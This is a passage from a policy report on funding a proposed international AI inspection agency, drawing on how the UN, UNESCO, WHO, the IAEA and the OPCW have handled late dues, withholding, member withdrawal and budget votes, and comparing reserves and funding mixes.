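Delay could hurt a small developer more than the fee does. A company with one product may run out of money during a six-month wait, while a large competitor can keep selling its older models. The agency should publish waiting times and never sell a place at the front of the queue. Drug companies have paid around $100 million for transferable vouchers that entitle a drug to a faster review by the US FDA, and few start-ups could afford that.

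## Preparing for late payment, withholding and withdrawal

An agency that depends on dues has to plan for members that pay late, refuse to pay or leave. A late payer causes a cash shortage that ends when the money arrives. A member that withholds still owes the money, so its debt grows while the agency decides what to cut. A member that leaves owes nothing for later years, so the agency has to shrink or charge the others more.

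Budget officers often can't tell whether they are facing late payment, withholding or withdrawal. In May 2026 the UN said that the United States owed it more than $4 billion. The US government says the total is much lower and calls about $153.4 million "policy-based withholdings", including $10.6 million for the Human Rights Council, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*. The administration also says that its dues are conditional (PassBlue's *The UN Chief's Plan to Ease the Organization's Cash Crunch* (2026)). The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the administration had not told the UN whether it would ever pay the rest of what it owed.

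### Losing the vote and leaving

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two years. The Assembly can make an exception if the member fell behind for reasons beyond its control. The IAEA's Statute has the same rule for votes in the agency's own bodies. Venezuela, which owed the UN about $38 million in January 2026, has lost its vote there. A UN official quoted in *UN warns of risk of 'imminent financial collapse'* (Massoud, 2026) did not expect Venezuela to pay, because of sanctions and a lack of money.

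The two-year limit lets large payers owe a lot of money before they lose their vote. At the example agency, a member whose dues are $110 million a year could run up a debt of $219 million and keep its vote, as long as it then paid each new bill. A member that withheld a tenth of its dues every year could keep its vote for almost 20 years.

Powerful members have also escaped the penalty. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for peacekeeping operations they opposed. When the Soviet Union reached the limit in 1964, the Assembly avoided formal votes for almost a whole session so it would not have to apply Article 19. The United States had wanted to enforce the rule but gave up in 1965 and reserved the right to make exceptions for itself.

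Still, American governments have cared about keeping their vote. In late 1999 the United States paid just enough to avoid losing it. Eugene Chen, a former UN official, told Reuters in August 2026 that the United States would probably lose its vote in January 2027 without further payments. It paid $827 million in September, but whether that is enough has not been confirmed.

The rules for leaving differ much more than the rules on voting:

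| Organization | Notice a member must give | What a departing member owes |
|---|---|---|
| International Labour Organization (ILO) | Two years | All its dues, which it must have paid by the time it leaves |
| UNESCO | Until the end of the following calendar year | Any debt on the day it leaves |
| IAEA | None | Its dues for the year in which it leaves |
| OPCW | 90 days, with a statement of the extraordinary events behind the decision | No specific rule |
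| ICAO | One year | No specific rule |
| WHO | No exit clause, but the United States reserved a right to leave on a year's notice when it joined | Under the same American reservation, its dues for the current year |

The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause. An AI agency would be safest adopting UNESCO's, which would give it one to two years' notice before a member leaves. But notice helps only if the departing member keeps paying, and no court will make a government pay what it owes. The agency may have its best chance of collecting the debt when the government wants to rejoin.

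### What happened when the United States left

In November 1975 the United States gave notice that it would leave the ILO, which sets international standards for working conditions. The United States complained that the organization had become too political and judged communist countries too gently. When the United States left in November 1977, the ILO lost a quarter of its dues. The ILO cut its spending by about a fifth and abolished more than 200 posts, and some other governments gave extra money. The United States returned in February 1980, satisfied that the ILO had improved.

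UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, waited much longer. The United States left at the end of 1984, complaining about the agency's politics, management and budget. Britain and Singapore left a year later. UNESCO lost almost 30 percent of its dues and cut hundreds of posts. A new director-general took over in 1987 and began reforms, but the United States did not return until 2003.

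In October 2011 UNESCO's members admitted Palestine. American laws from the 1990s forbid payments to UN agencies that admit Palestine as a full member, so the United States stopped paying immediately, though it remained a member. UNESCO froze hiring and appealed for emergency donations. For 2014 and 2015 its members approved a budget of $653 million but planned to spend only $507 million. The United States lost its vote in 2013, announced in 2017 that it would leave, and left at the end of 2018 owing more than $600 million. It rejoined in 2023 and promised to pay off the debt. In 2025 it announced that it would leave again, effective 31 December 2026. UNESCO expected to lose only about 8 percent of its total income this time, because it had found more money elsewhere.

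The United States stopped funding UNESCO in 2011 because American laws bar funding for UN agencies that admit Palestine as a full member. An AI agency could lose its largest contributor in the same way, even if its staff did nothing wrong. Its legal form may affect this risk. When Palestine joined the OPCW in 2018, the United States kept paying, probably because the OPCW is an independent organization and not a UN agency. Austria wants its AI centre to be under UN auspices, so its lawyers should check whether the American laws would apply.

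The United States gave WHO a year's notice of withdrawal in January 2025 and left on 22 January 2026 without paying about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025. WHO had already cut its planned budget by a fifth and expected to lose nearly a quarter of its posts by mid-2026.

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the US government to leave 66 more bodies, 35 outside the UN and 31 within it. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026) lists the IPCC, which Curl used to estimate the cost of building scientific consensus on AI. It does not list the IAEA, the OPCW or ICAO, but says Trump's review of other organizations continues.

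Staying off the list doesn't guarantee payment. In October, Stricker (2026) reported American limits on funding for two leading nonproliferation agencies in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*. The State Department had described both agencies as directly advancing American national security.

### How the UN ran short of cash

The largest payers also pay late. China paid its 2025 UN dues on 29 October, according to Global Issues' *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (2025). It paid $641.4 million towards the UN's regular budget in September 2026. By late August 2026, it had paid only part of that year's dues to the organization preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban, according to CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026). Russia had not paid its 2025 UN dues by December 2025, and Japan owed $152 million in spring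 2026 (UN, 2026). Since the early 1980s, the United States has normally paid late in the calendar year, after its new fiscal year begins.

The UN used to handle such delays by spending more slowly until the money came. But in 2025 it collected only 76.7 percent of its dues and ended the year with a record $1.56 billion outstanding, Massoud reports. Salaries take about 70 percent of the regular budget, and the UN can't borrow from banks, so it borrowed from its own funds. Navarro (2026), in *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs*, lists $250 million from the working capital fund, $226.9 million from a special account and $130 million from closed tribunals. Together these equalled about two months of spending, and the UN still nearly ran out of cash in December.

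Members then approved a 2026 budget of $3.45 billion, $270 million less than in 2025, and abolished 2,900 posts, according to IISD. The budget cut was less than a fifth of what members had failed to pay. On 1 July the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the regular budget had no cash beyond August.

The American and Chinese payments in September kept the UN operating. By the end of that month, unpaid dues for the regular budget had fallen to $1.46 billion, and one member owed more than 90 percent of that, according to Press Trust of India's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). Members owed even more for peacekeeping, $4.1 billion. In October 2025 the United States had agreed to pay $682 million of its $1.4 billion peacekeeping bill for the year. The UN responded with plans to cut a quarter of its peacekeepers and other mission staff,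 according to Bloomberg Government's *US Agrees to Pay Some But Not All of Its UN Peacekeeping* (2025).

An old accounting rule made the shortage worse. The UN had to credit unspent budget funds to its members against later dues, even if the funds were unspent because the UN had never received them. If a member withheld $110 million from the example agency, and the agency then spent $390 million of its $500 million budget, the UN's rule would require it to give its members $110 million in credits. A member with a 22 percent share would receive $24.2 million of that, even if it was the one that hadn't paid.

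In June 2026 the General Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial, so that the UN returns unspent money to members only if it has the cash. Without the change, the UN would have had to return $420 million from the regular budget in January 2027, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). An AI agency can include the new rule in its financial rules from the start, at no cost to members that pay.

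The inspection agencies have the same problem on a smaller scale. In May 2026 the EU (2026) said that members had yet to pay the IAEA €124.2 million, nearly a third of the dues for 2025, and called the increase in unpaid dues unprecedented. A month later the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board that it could cover its operations only until mid-August. *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, in The Korea Times, says that the United States and China, whose dues together make up 45 percent of the budget, have both increasingly failed to pay on time. The article, by two former Australian officials, calls these delays bullying and warns that they could influence the agency's priorities. The OPCW's current arrears are unconfirmed, but when its members approved its budget for 2026 and 2027, they acknowledged that late payments harm its operations.

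### The case for withholding

A government that pays 22 percent of a budget has one vote, the same as a government that pays 0.001 percent. If the organization wastes money and ignores complaints, withholding may be the only way to get its attention. Even Grossi, whose agency depends on American dues and who was running for UN secretary-general, said in August 2026 that he did not find withholding "illogical". He also said that other large contributors privately agree with much of the American criticism, though he called dues an obligation, according to TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*.

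The budget dispute of the 1980s is good evidence for this view. In 1985 Congress limited American payments to 20 percent of the UN's budget, instead of the 25 percent the country owed, until large payers received votes on the budget in proportion to their dues. The UN never introduced such votes, but in December 1986 the General Assembly agreed to seek consensus on its budgets, which gave large payers more influence, and to cut staff by about 15 percent. Members are unlikely to have agreed to this so quickly without the shortage of money.

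The United States continued to build up arrears in the 1990s. In 1999 Congress passed a deal, named after Senators Jesse Helms and Joe Biden, that offered the UN $926 million in stages if it met certain conditions. The most important was a lower ceiling on American dues. The General Assembly lowered the ceiling from 25 to 22 percent in December 2000, and most of the money followed. In 2001 the UN's head of management expected unpaid dues to fall from $1.9 billion to about $600 million, but he warned that the organization had "no reserves, no capital and no borrowing capacity" (UN News (2001)).

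The United States gained more from this deal than the other members did. Three percentage points of the 2026 budget come to about $104 million, so at that rate the lower ceiling would save the country more than $926 million in nine years. The other members have covered the difference ever since, but the United States' promise to pay on time did not last.

The latest withholding has also had results. According to Navarro, a financial controller, the American mission to the UN says that the 2026 budget saves the United States $570 million and removes nearly 2,600 posts. The $570 million is puzzling, since the American share of a $270 million cut, at 22 percent, is only $59 million. Navarro accepts that the UN has duplicated work, but argues that nobody can judge its efficiency while its spending depends on when money arrives. A manager who is short of cash leaves posts vacant and delays whatever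 is easiest to delay, which may be the most useful work.

Withholding can win changes to budgets, voting practices and dues, but there is much weaker evidence that it improves an organization's work, and the concessions haven't stopped the same member from withholding again. This is dangerous for an inspectorate, because withholding works equally well for a government that wants to suppress a finding. An AI agency could give large payers a legitimate way to limit spending, such as the double majority on budgets described earlier, and refuse to negotiate over unpaid dues.

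### When states leave

Leaving an international organization used to be rare. The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas (2019) studied about 200 withdrawals from 493 organizations since 1945. They found that states were more likely to leave when their preferences differed from those of other members, when an important member had already left, and when the organization had fewer democratic members. They also found that nationalism, which many people blame for exits, was not the main cause in the past.

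All three conditions could apply to an AI agency that included the United States and China. The effect of earlier departures matters most for its budget. The United Kingdom and Singapore followed the United States out of UNESCO, and Argentina followed it out of WHO. If the United Kingdom left the example agency after the United States, the loss would grow from $110 million to $130 million.

In a later book, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that governments often leave international organizations, or threaten to, as a way to negotiate. For example, the United States gave notice in 2018 that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, because it thought the rates for delivering foreign parcels were too low. Members agreed in September 2019 to let it set its own rates, and it stayed. An AI agency should therefore use the notice period to find out what the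 departing member wants, even if it then has to refuse.

These findings predate the January 2026 order, which covers 66 bodies. Many of these are UN offices that a state can't formally leave, so the 66 aren't directly comparable with the 200 earlier cases. Still, a planner should assume that the risk of losing the largest payer is higher than the historical average.

### Stress-testing the example agency

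The example agency spends about $42 million a month. Suppose it begins with one month of spending in its working capital fund. If the United States stopped paying its 22 percent share, the agency would lose $110 million a year, or $9.2 million a month. The fund would cover the shortfall for about four and a half months.

Under a compute key, the largest payer could owe 75 percent of the budget, slightly more than the American share assumed earlier. If it did not pay, the agency would lose $375 million a year, and the same fund would last only about six weeks. The remaining $125 million would not cover the payroll, so the agency would have to close or find another source of money.

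These calculations assume that everyone else pays evenly through the year. Suppose instead that the United States and China both pay their UN-scale dues in full at the end of October, and all other members pay in January. The agency would start with $290 million, enough to last until the end of July. With the fund, it could continue until the end of August, still two months before the American and Chinese payments arrive. To last until then, it would need about $127 million in reserve, or three months of spending.

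The agency also can't cut its spending as quickly as a member can stop paying, because it has staff contracts and building leases. If it took a year to reduce its spending steadily from $500 million to $390 million, it would need about $55 million to cover the difference, plus severance pay. A one-month reserve would run out before the cuts were complete.

### Larger reserves and lower ceilings

The time a reserve buys depends only on its size and the missing member's share. Dividing the months of spending in the reserve by that share gives the number of months it would last:

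| Reserve | 10% payer stops | 22% payer stops | 46% payer stops | 75% payer stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month ($42 million) | 10 months | 4.5 months | 2.2 months | 1.3 months |
| Three months ($125 million) | 30 months | 14 months | 6.5 months | 4 months |
| Six months ($250 million) | 60 months | 27 months | 13 months | 8 months |

The 46 percent column is the American share under the even blend of the UN scale and the compute key. On the UN scale, a three-month reserve is enough for a year of orderly cuts. Collecting it over five years would add 5 percent to members' dues. The treaty should also bar a departing member from taking back its share of the reserve, which would be $27.5 million for a member paying 22 percent of the dues.

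The IAEA secretariat has proposed a working capital fund of one-twelfth of the regular budget, which the EU supports. On the 2026 budget that would be about €37 million, less than a third of the €124.2 million that members had failed to pay. The UN expected to collect only 91.1 percent of its dues in 2026, even before anyone knew how much the United States would pay. If the example agency collected the same share, it would be $44.5 million short, which would use up a one-month reserve in one year. The Center on International Cooperation's *Financing the United Nations* (2026) recommends basing budget proposals on realistic assumptions about payment, so that a reserve is available for real emergencies.

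A large reserve can also make members careless about paying, because missed payments do no harm at first. The agency should require members to refill the reserve by a fixed date and publish which members caused each withdrawal from it.

A lower ceiling on each member's share reduces the loss when a large contributor stops paying. In 1985 Sweden's prime minister, Olof Palme, suggested that the UN lower its ceiling to depend less on one country. If the example agency capped every member at 10 percent, an American exit would cost it $50 million instead of $110 million. But the United States and China would save $110 million a year between them, and the other members' bills would rise by 38 percent. Japan's would grow from $34.7 million to about $48 million. A cap this low is hard to defend because the two countries it helps have the largest AI industries.

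### Deposits, reallocation and lost benefits

Paying in advance would protect the agency if a large payer stopped paying, without changing anyone's share. Each member could deposit a year's dues when it joined, and the agency would draw on the deposit if that member missed its payments. Because the deposit grows with the share, it would cover any member's unpaid dues for 12 months, even if that member's share was 75 percent, and a deposit of two years' dues would cover 24 months.

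The deposits would be hard to raise. The United States would have to deposit $110 million under the UN scale or $350 million under the compute key, on top of its first year's dues. Congress normally approves such spending one year at a time, so a one-off payment at the founding may be easier to win than a promise to pay for several years. A poor member could pay its deposit in instalments, since its share is too small for the delay to endanger the agency.

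Automatic reallocation would make the remaining members cover the shortfall. If a member paying 22 percent left, the others' bills would rise by 28 percent. China's would grow from $100 million to $128 million, and the poor state in the earlier example would owe about $313,000 instead of $244,000. If a member paying 75 percent left, every remaining bill would quadruple, and more members would probably leave.

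Reallocating a missing contribution to the other members also rewards the member that stops paying, because the others then pay for inspections it wants. The agency could limit this by raising the other members' bills only after a formal exit, and by no more than 10 percent. If a member that paid 22 percent of the budget left, the increase would bring in $39 million, about a third of the loss, and spending cuts would have to cover the rest. Members in arrears should remain liable for their own debts.

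The other protections help after a member stops paying, but the threat of losing benefits might persuade it to keep paying. Losing a vote matters little to a government that can get what it wants in other ways, so an AI agency could also suspend a non-payer's seat on its governing council, its right to nominate senior staff and its companies' right to bid for contracts. These penalties could begin after six months instead of two years. The ITU charges interest on late dues, which might encourage governments to pay earlier. At an assumed 5 percent a year, a government that paid $110 million ten months late would owe $4.6 million in interest. A government that refused to pay its dues on principle would probably refuse to pay the interest too.

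Certificates could give the agency more leverage if members banned uncertified models from their markets. Suppose seven of the ten developers in the earlier example were American and the United States withheld its $110 million. The agency could cover the gap by adding $15.7 million to each of those seven companies' fees, roughly doubling their normal bill. The companies would have a strong reason to ask Congress to pay. But the United States might call this a tax on its companies and retaliate against the countries that enforced it, as it threatened to do over the shipping charge.

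The agency should never suspend inspections in a country for non-payment, because a government with something to hide would welcome the suspension. It should also keep sending urgent safety warnings to countries that haven't paid, since an accident there could harm other countries.

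## Setting budget rules and combining the sources

A government can keep an inspectorate short of money by withholding its dues or by refusing to approve the budget. A member that can block a budget increase has power over the agency even if all the money comes from dues.

Suppose prices rise 4 percent, so the example agency needs $520 million next year to do the work that $500 million pays for now. If members decide by consensus and one objects, they will usually fall back on the old $500 million, which cuts the programme in real terms without breaking any rule. A member that wants more inspections cannot use an objection in the same way, because blocking the budget would only leave the agency with less. Consensus therefore favours whichever member wants to spend least. That is often a large payer, because large payers owe more of any increase. The United States would owe $4.4 million of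 the extra $20 million, while Tuvalu would owe $200.

### Who adopts the budget

At all three of the model agencies, a smaller council reviews the draft before the full membership adopts it. Their founding treaties set different majorities:

| | IAEA | OPCW | ICAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review | Board of Governors | Executive Council | Council |
| Majority needed there | Two-thirds of those voting | Two-thirds of all its members | More than half of all its members |
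| Final adoption | General Conference | Conference of the States Parties | Assembly |
| Majority needed there | Two-thirds of those voting | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds of those voting | More than half of those voting |
| Can the full membership change the draft? | No, it can only approve the draft or send it back | Yes | Yes |

The IAEA's rules give its board the most control. The board has 35 members, so 12 votes against can block a budget even if every member votes. The board always includes the countries with the most advanced nuclear industries, which are mostly large contributors.

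At the OPCW, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives members 24 hours to seek consensus before they can vote on a matter of substance. In practice, all three agencies try to agree on budgets without voting. ICAO has the lowest voting threshold, yet its budget has fallen in real terms, so members do not necessarily outvote large payers even when the rules make it easy.

### Zero growth and the Geneva Group

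Large payers often decide what they will accept before a budget reaches a vote. According to Carlson and Tilemann (2026), the main Western contributors began consulting as the Geneva Group in the 1960s to hold down the costs of international organizations, whose membership was growing quickly. In the 1980s the group began to impose zero real growth on budgets across the UN system.

The group has no formal authority over the IAEA's budget. But Shea reports that the agency prepares its safeguards estimates using guidance from the director general and informal indications of what the group wants. A director general who expects a proposal to fail may never make it, and then no vote shows who opposed it. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards, did win a substantial increase, but it took him years to convince the board.

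Zero growth has some merit because it forces managers to drop old work before adding new work. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sustaining the nuclear watchdog with a grand budgetary bargain* reports that the IAEA's management and administration costs fell as a share of its regular budget over several years. But the agency also came to use voluntary contributions for core work, including safeguards. In *What Price Nuclear Governance?*, Trevor Findlay concludes that the IAEA lacked enough funding for its core functions. A freeze on dues may therefore save governments less than it seems to, and give the donors that fill the gap more control over the agency's spending.

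A freeze also gives opponents of a particular task a respectable reason to vote against it. *Budget Battles at the UN* (2025), by the Geneva human rights group ISHR, describes how states use the UN's budget committee to try to defund human rights work, and lists zero growth as one of the obstacles to funding that work. Russia and Iran tried something similar at the OPCW in 2018.

### The dispute over attributing chemical attacks

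Until 2017 a joint team from the UN and the OPCW investigated who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed the team's renewal in the UN Security Council. In June 2018 a special session of the OPCW's members approved a British-led proposal for the organization to identify the attackers itself. The proposal easily won the two-thirds majority it needed, according to The Moscow Times (2018). Russia had no veto in the OPCW, but the new team still needed a budget.

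The 2019 budget (OPCW (2018)) would raise spending on ordinary programmes by €1.42 million, or 2.1 percent, to pay for the new work. The director-general, Fernando Arias, planned about ten new posts and abolished four others. He also wanted to spend €677,750 left over from 2016 on the team's computer systems. Russia's share of the €1.42 million was probably less than €40,000, so Russia was almost certainly objecting to the task rather than the cost.

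The Executive Council normally agrees on the draft budget by consensus and sends it to the full conference. In October, 27 council members voted to send it, five voted against and eight abstained, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Eighty-Ninth Session of the Executive Council* (2018). The motion failed because it needed 28 votes from the 41-member council, so abstaining had the same effect as voting no. The council voted again on 5 November, and the motion passed by 29 votes to three, with seven abstentions. Argentina, which had abstained in October, and Senegal, which had not voted, both voted yes (OPCW's *Report of the Sixty-First Meeting of the Executive Council* (2018)).

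The full conference met two weeks later. Russia and China proposed that a working group review the June decision before any investigations began, and lost 82 to 30. Russia and Iran then offered three amendments to the budget, citing the "traditional principle" of zero nominal growth. According to Sanders-Zakre (2019), in *Russia Blocks Consensus at CWC Conference*, the amendments would have gutted the funding for the investigations. None received more than 29 votes. India supported all three but abstained on the budget itself, which passed 99 to 27, with 18 abstentions (OPCW, *Report of the Twenty-Third Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, 2018). Gulf Times' *Chemical arms body wins more funding* reported that this was the OPCW's first vote on its budget.

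The method of counting votes decided the outcome. Since abstentions did not count, the budget needed 84 of 126 votes. If the convention had required two-thirds of all 193 members, the budget would have needed 129 votes and failed. Under a consensus rule, Russia alone could have blocked it.

Russia denied that it was trying to "kill" the budget and said it wanted a version that everyone could accept. Its ambassador accused the United States of misleading and intimidating small countries to win their votes, according to TASS's *US used misinformation, intimidation to secure OPCW vote it sought, says envoy* (2018). The Russian complaint has some merit, because members that lose a budget vote have to pay for work they consider illegitimate, and some may stop paying if they lose often. Russia reserved the right to hold back part of its 2019 dues if the OPCW kept Russia's share of the unspent money.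 Whether it withheld any dues is unconfirmed.

As a concession, the majority also agreed in the decision that future budgets should not exceed the 2018 level of €66.8 million, apart from temporary extra money for the attribution work from 2019 to 2021. The investigators got their funding, but the OPCW's other programmes faced zero nominal growth. Arias had argued that the organization could not keep absorbing price increases in this way, and wanted zero real growth as a minimum.

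Members also had to vote on the 2020 budget, which included money for the team, according to Qantara's *Russia loses bid to block new Syria chemical weapons probe*. CBW Events reports that opponents of the team forced votes on budgets at several later conferences. The team kept working, and in April 2020 it concluded in its first report that the Syrian air force had probably carried out three chemical attacks in 2017.

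This is good evidence that a majority can protect an unpopular investigation from a determined minority. But the United States, the largest payer, was in the majority. If it had been the main opponent, the others could still have adopted the budget, but they could not have made the United States pay.

### Budget rules for an AI agency

An AI agency could pass its budget by two-thirds of those voting, as the OPCW's full conference does, but it should not let its council stop the budget, as the OPCW's council almost did. If the council has not sent a draft by a fixed date, the director should be able to submit one directly to the full membership.

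The treaty should also set a default budget for years when members fail to adopt one. The safest default is last year's budget plus inflation. In the earlier example, the agency would get its $520 million unless enough members agreed on a different figure, so a member that wanted a freeze would have to find allies. Large payers may resist automatic increases, but capping them at perhaps 5 percent a year would make them easier to accept.

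The OPCW's 2019 budget would still have passed under a double majority, which also requires the support of members paying two-thirds of the dues. On today's UN scale, China and Russia pay 22 percent, and the other 25 countries that opposed the budget would probably add little more than one point. But the United States and China together could block any new task. The fallback would protect the agency's existing work but not a team it had yet to hire. The founders should therefore write the most contested tasks into the treaty and fund them in the first budget. These would include surprise inspections and investigations into who caused a serious incident.

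### Matching the money to the task

The agency should never depend on voluntary money to pay inspectors, investigate violations, publish findings or guard unreleased models. The IAEA has a policy against using extrabudgetary money for safeguards inspectors' salaries, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *GAO Report Highlights Funding Pressures at IAEA*. This protects inspectors from donors, but it means donors can't help cover those salaries when inflation outpaces dues. IAEA officials say the policy makes zero real growth harder to manage. An AI agency with the same policy would need dues that keep up with its costs.

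Dues should cover the $350 million that the example budget allots to staff, inspections, secure facilities and administration. For the $150 million in testing, fees suit tests that a developer needs before it can sell a model, and a levy suits work that no single company orders, such as designing a new test for cyberattack skills. The agency should still collect enough in dues to test a model whose developer refuses to pay.

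Voluntary money can pay for training, pilot projects, extra computing time and other work that the agency can postpone if a donor leaves. Curl also considers it acceptable for one-off reports. Donors can add money to a contested task once dues cover its core. In 2018 several governments pledged extra money for the OPCW's attribution work, according to Sanders-Zakre's *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* (2018).

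Selling standards could also bring in some money. Curl reports that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) earned nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on the sale of its standards. But an AI agency should probably publish its safety standards for free, since small developers are less likely to follow standards they have to buy.

### What happens when the largest state leaves

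The table compares three ways to raise $500 million. The 22 percent is the UN's current ceiling, and the other shares are assumptions.

| Mix | Sources | Share from the largest state | Yearly loss if it leaves | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500 million in dues | 22% | $110 million | $390 million |
| B | $300 million in dues, $150 million from a levy, $50 million in fees | 22% of dues, 80% of the levy and fees | $226 million | $274 million |
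| C | $400 million in voluntary money from governments, $100 million from foundations | 40% of the governments' money | $160 million | $340 million |

Mix B has the most kinds of income but loses the most money if one government leaves. Having several sources protects an agency only if they are unlikely to fail at the same time. In Mix B, the same government decides whether to pay its dues, impose the levy and require its companies to have certificates. If it leaves, the agency loses $66 million in dues and $160 million from companies. The remaining $274 million would not cover the $350 million that the agency needs before it tests any models.

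A smaller workload would offset some of Mix B's loss, since the agency would no longer test models for the departed state's companies. But those could be the models that worry the other members most.

The results change a lot with the assumptions:

| Mix | Lower share | Loss | Higher share | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% of dues | $50 million | 46% of dues | $230 million |
| B | 40% of the levy and fees | $146 million | 95% of the levy and fees | $256 million |
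| C | 20% of governments' money | $80 million | 60% of governments' money | $240 million |

Mix B would lose more than Mix A unless the largest state supplied 22 percent or less of the levy and fees, which is unlikely while most leading developers are in one country. If that state supplied 47 percent, Mix B would lose as much as Mix C.

Mix C would lose less than Mix A if its largest donor gave less than 27.5 percent of the governments' money. But voluntary funding tends to come from a few countries. Ten governments gave more than three-quarters of the voluntary money that the UN development system received from member states in 2023, according to the United Nations' *SG report on the QCPR* (2025).

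Voluntary funding can also fall without any member leaving. Contributions to the UN's development and humanitarian work fell by almost $9 billion in 2023, and almost 95 percent of the drop was in non-core funding, according to *The Perfect UN Financing Storm* (Hendra, 2025). Devex's *Money matters* puts the fall in the UN's total income at almost $10 billion after inflation and attributes $5.8 billion of it to the United States, which was still a member of the organizations it gave less to.

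The table also assumes that Mix C keeps all its foundation money. If 80 percent of that money came from the same country and its government stopped foundations from giving, the loss would rise from $160 million to $240 million.

Mix A is the safest of the three under the base assumptions, but it would still lose $210 million if two large payers, the United States and China, left. Mix B would lose $316 million from the same two departures if Chinese companies supplied another 15 percent of the levy and fees.

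Members could make Mix B safer by charging companies where they sell their models instead of where they have their headquarters. If the departing state accounted for 35 percent of sales, and the other members kept collecting in their own markets, the agency's loss would fall from $226 million to $136 million. With a mix of $400 million in dues and $100 million from a levy and fees, the agency would lose $123 million on the same assumptions. That is only $13 million more than under Mix A, and members would save $100 million a year in dues. The main risk is that the departing government would retaliate.

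Before choosing a mix, the founders should add up the money that each government could stop, whatever its source. For the largest state, this comes to 22 percent of the budget in Mix A, 45 percent in Mix B and 32 percent in Mix C. The agency could publish the figure every year, and members could agree to change the mix if it passed 30 percent.

### From seed money to dues

The agency would need money before its first dues arrived. It could grow to its full size over four years:

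| Year | Budget | Seed money | Dues | Levy and fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $100 million | None | None |
| 2 | $250 million | $100 million | $150 million | None |
| 3 | $400 million | $50 million | $325 million | $25 million |
| 4 | $500 million | None | $400 million | $100 million |

In the first year, seed money would pay for recruitment, computer security and test design. Inspectors would start only in the second year, when dues could pay their salaries, so none of them would depend on a donor.

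Governments may give more if they know that early payments will reduce their later bills. The Chemical Weapons Convention, as reproduced by Lewik, deducts members' payments to the OPCW's preparatory commission from their contributions to the OPCW's regular budget. An AI agency that credited early payments this way would have to plan for the lost income. If governments supplied $200 million of the seed money and recovered it over ten years, the credits would reduce the agency's income by $20 million a year, and members would have to raise their dues to make up for it.

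The treaty should set a date by which dues must fund inspections and permanent staff, because donors and managers can get used to a temporary arrangement. In 2018 the OPCW's members encouraged the gradual move of all core programmes into the regular budget "in so far as practicable", but set no deadline. The OPCW's search for undeclared weapons in Syria still relies mainly on voluntary contributions. For the example agency, the deadline could be the start of the fourth year. After that, the agency could not use gifts for inspections or permanent staff. If members approved too little in dues, it would have to shrink its programme openly instead of asking a donor to cover the shortfall.

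The deadline also needs to work if ratification is slow. The organization preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban has collected dues from its members since the 1990s, although the treaty is still not in force. An AI treaty could likewise let a preparatory commission bill the states that have signed.

Members should review the arrangement after five years, when they would have real figures for testing costs, late payments and each country's share of the income. They could then change the dues formula or the size of the levy by a two-thirds vote. If they can't agree, the existing rules should stay in force. The OPCW's members also review their convention every five years, and in 2018 they failed for the first time to agree on a final document, because of the dispute over Syria. A similar deadlock could close an AI agency if its funding expired unless members renewed it.
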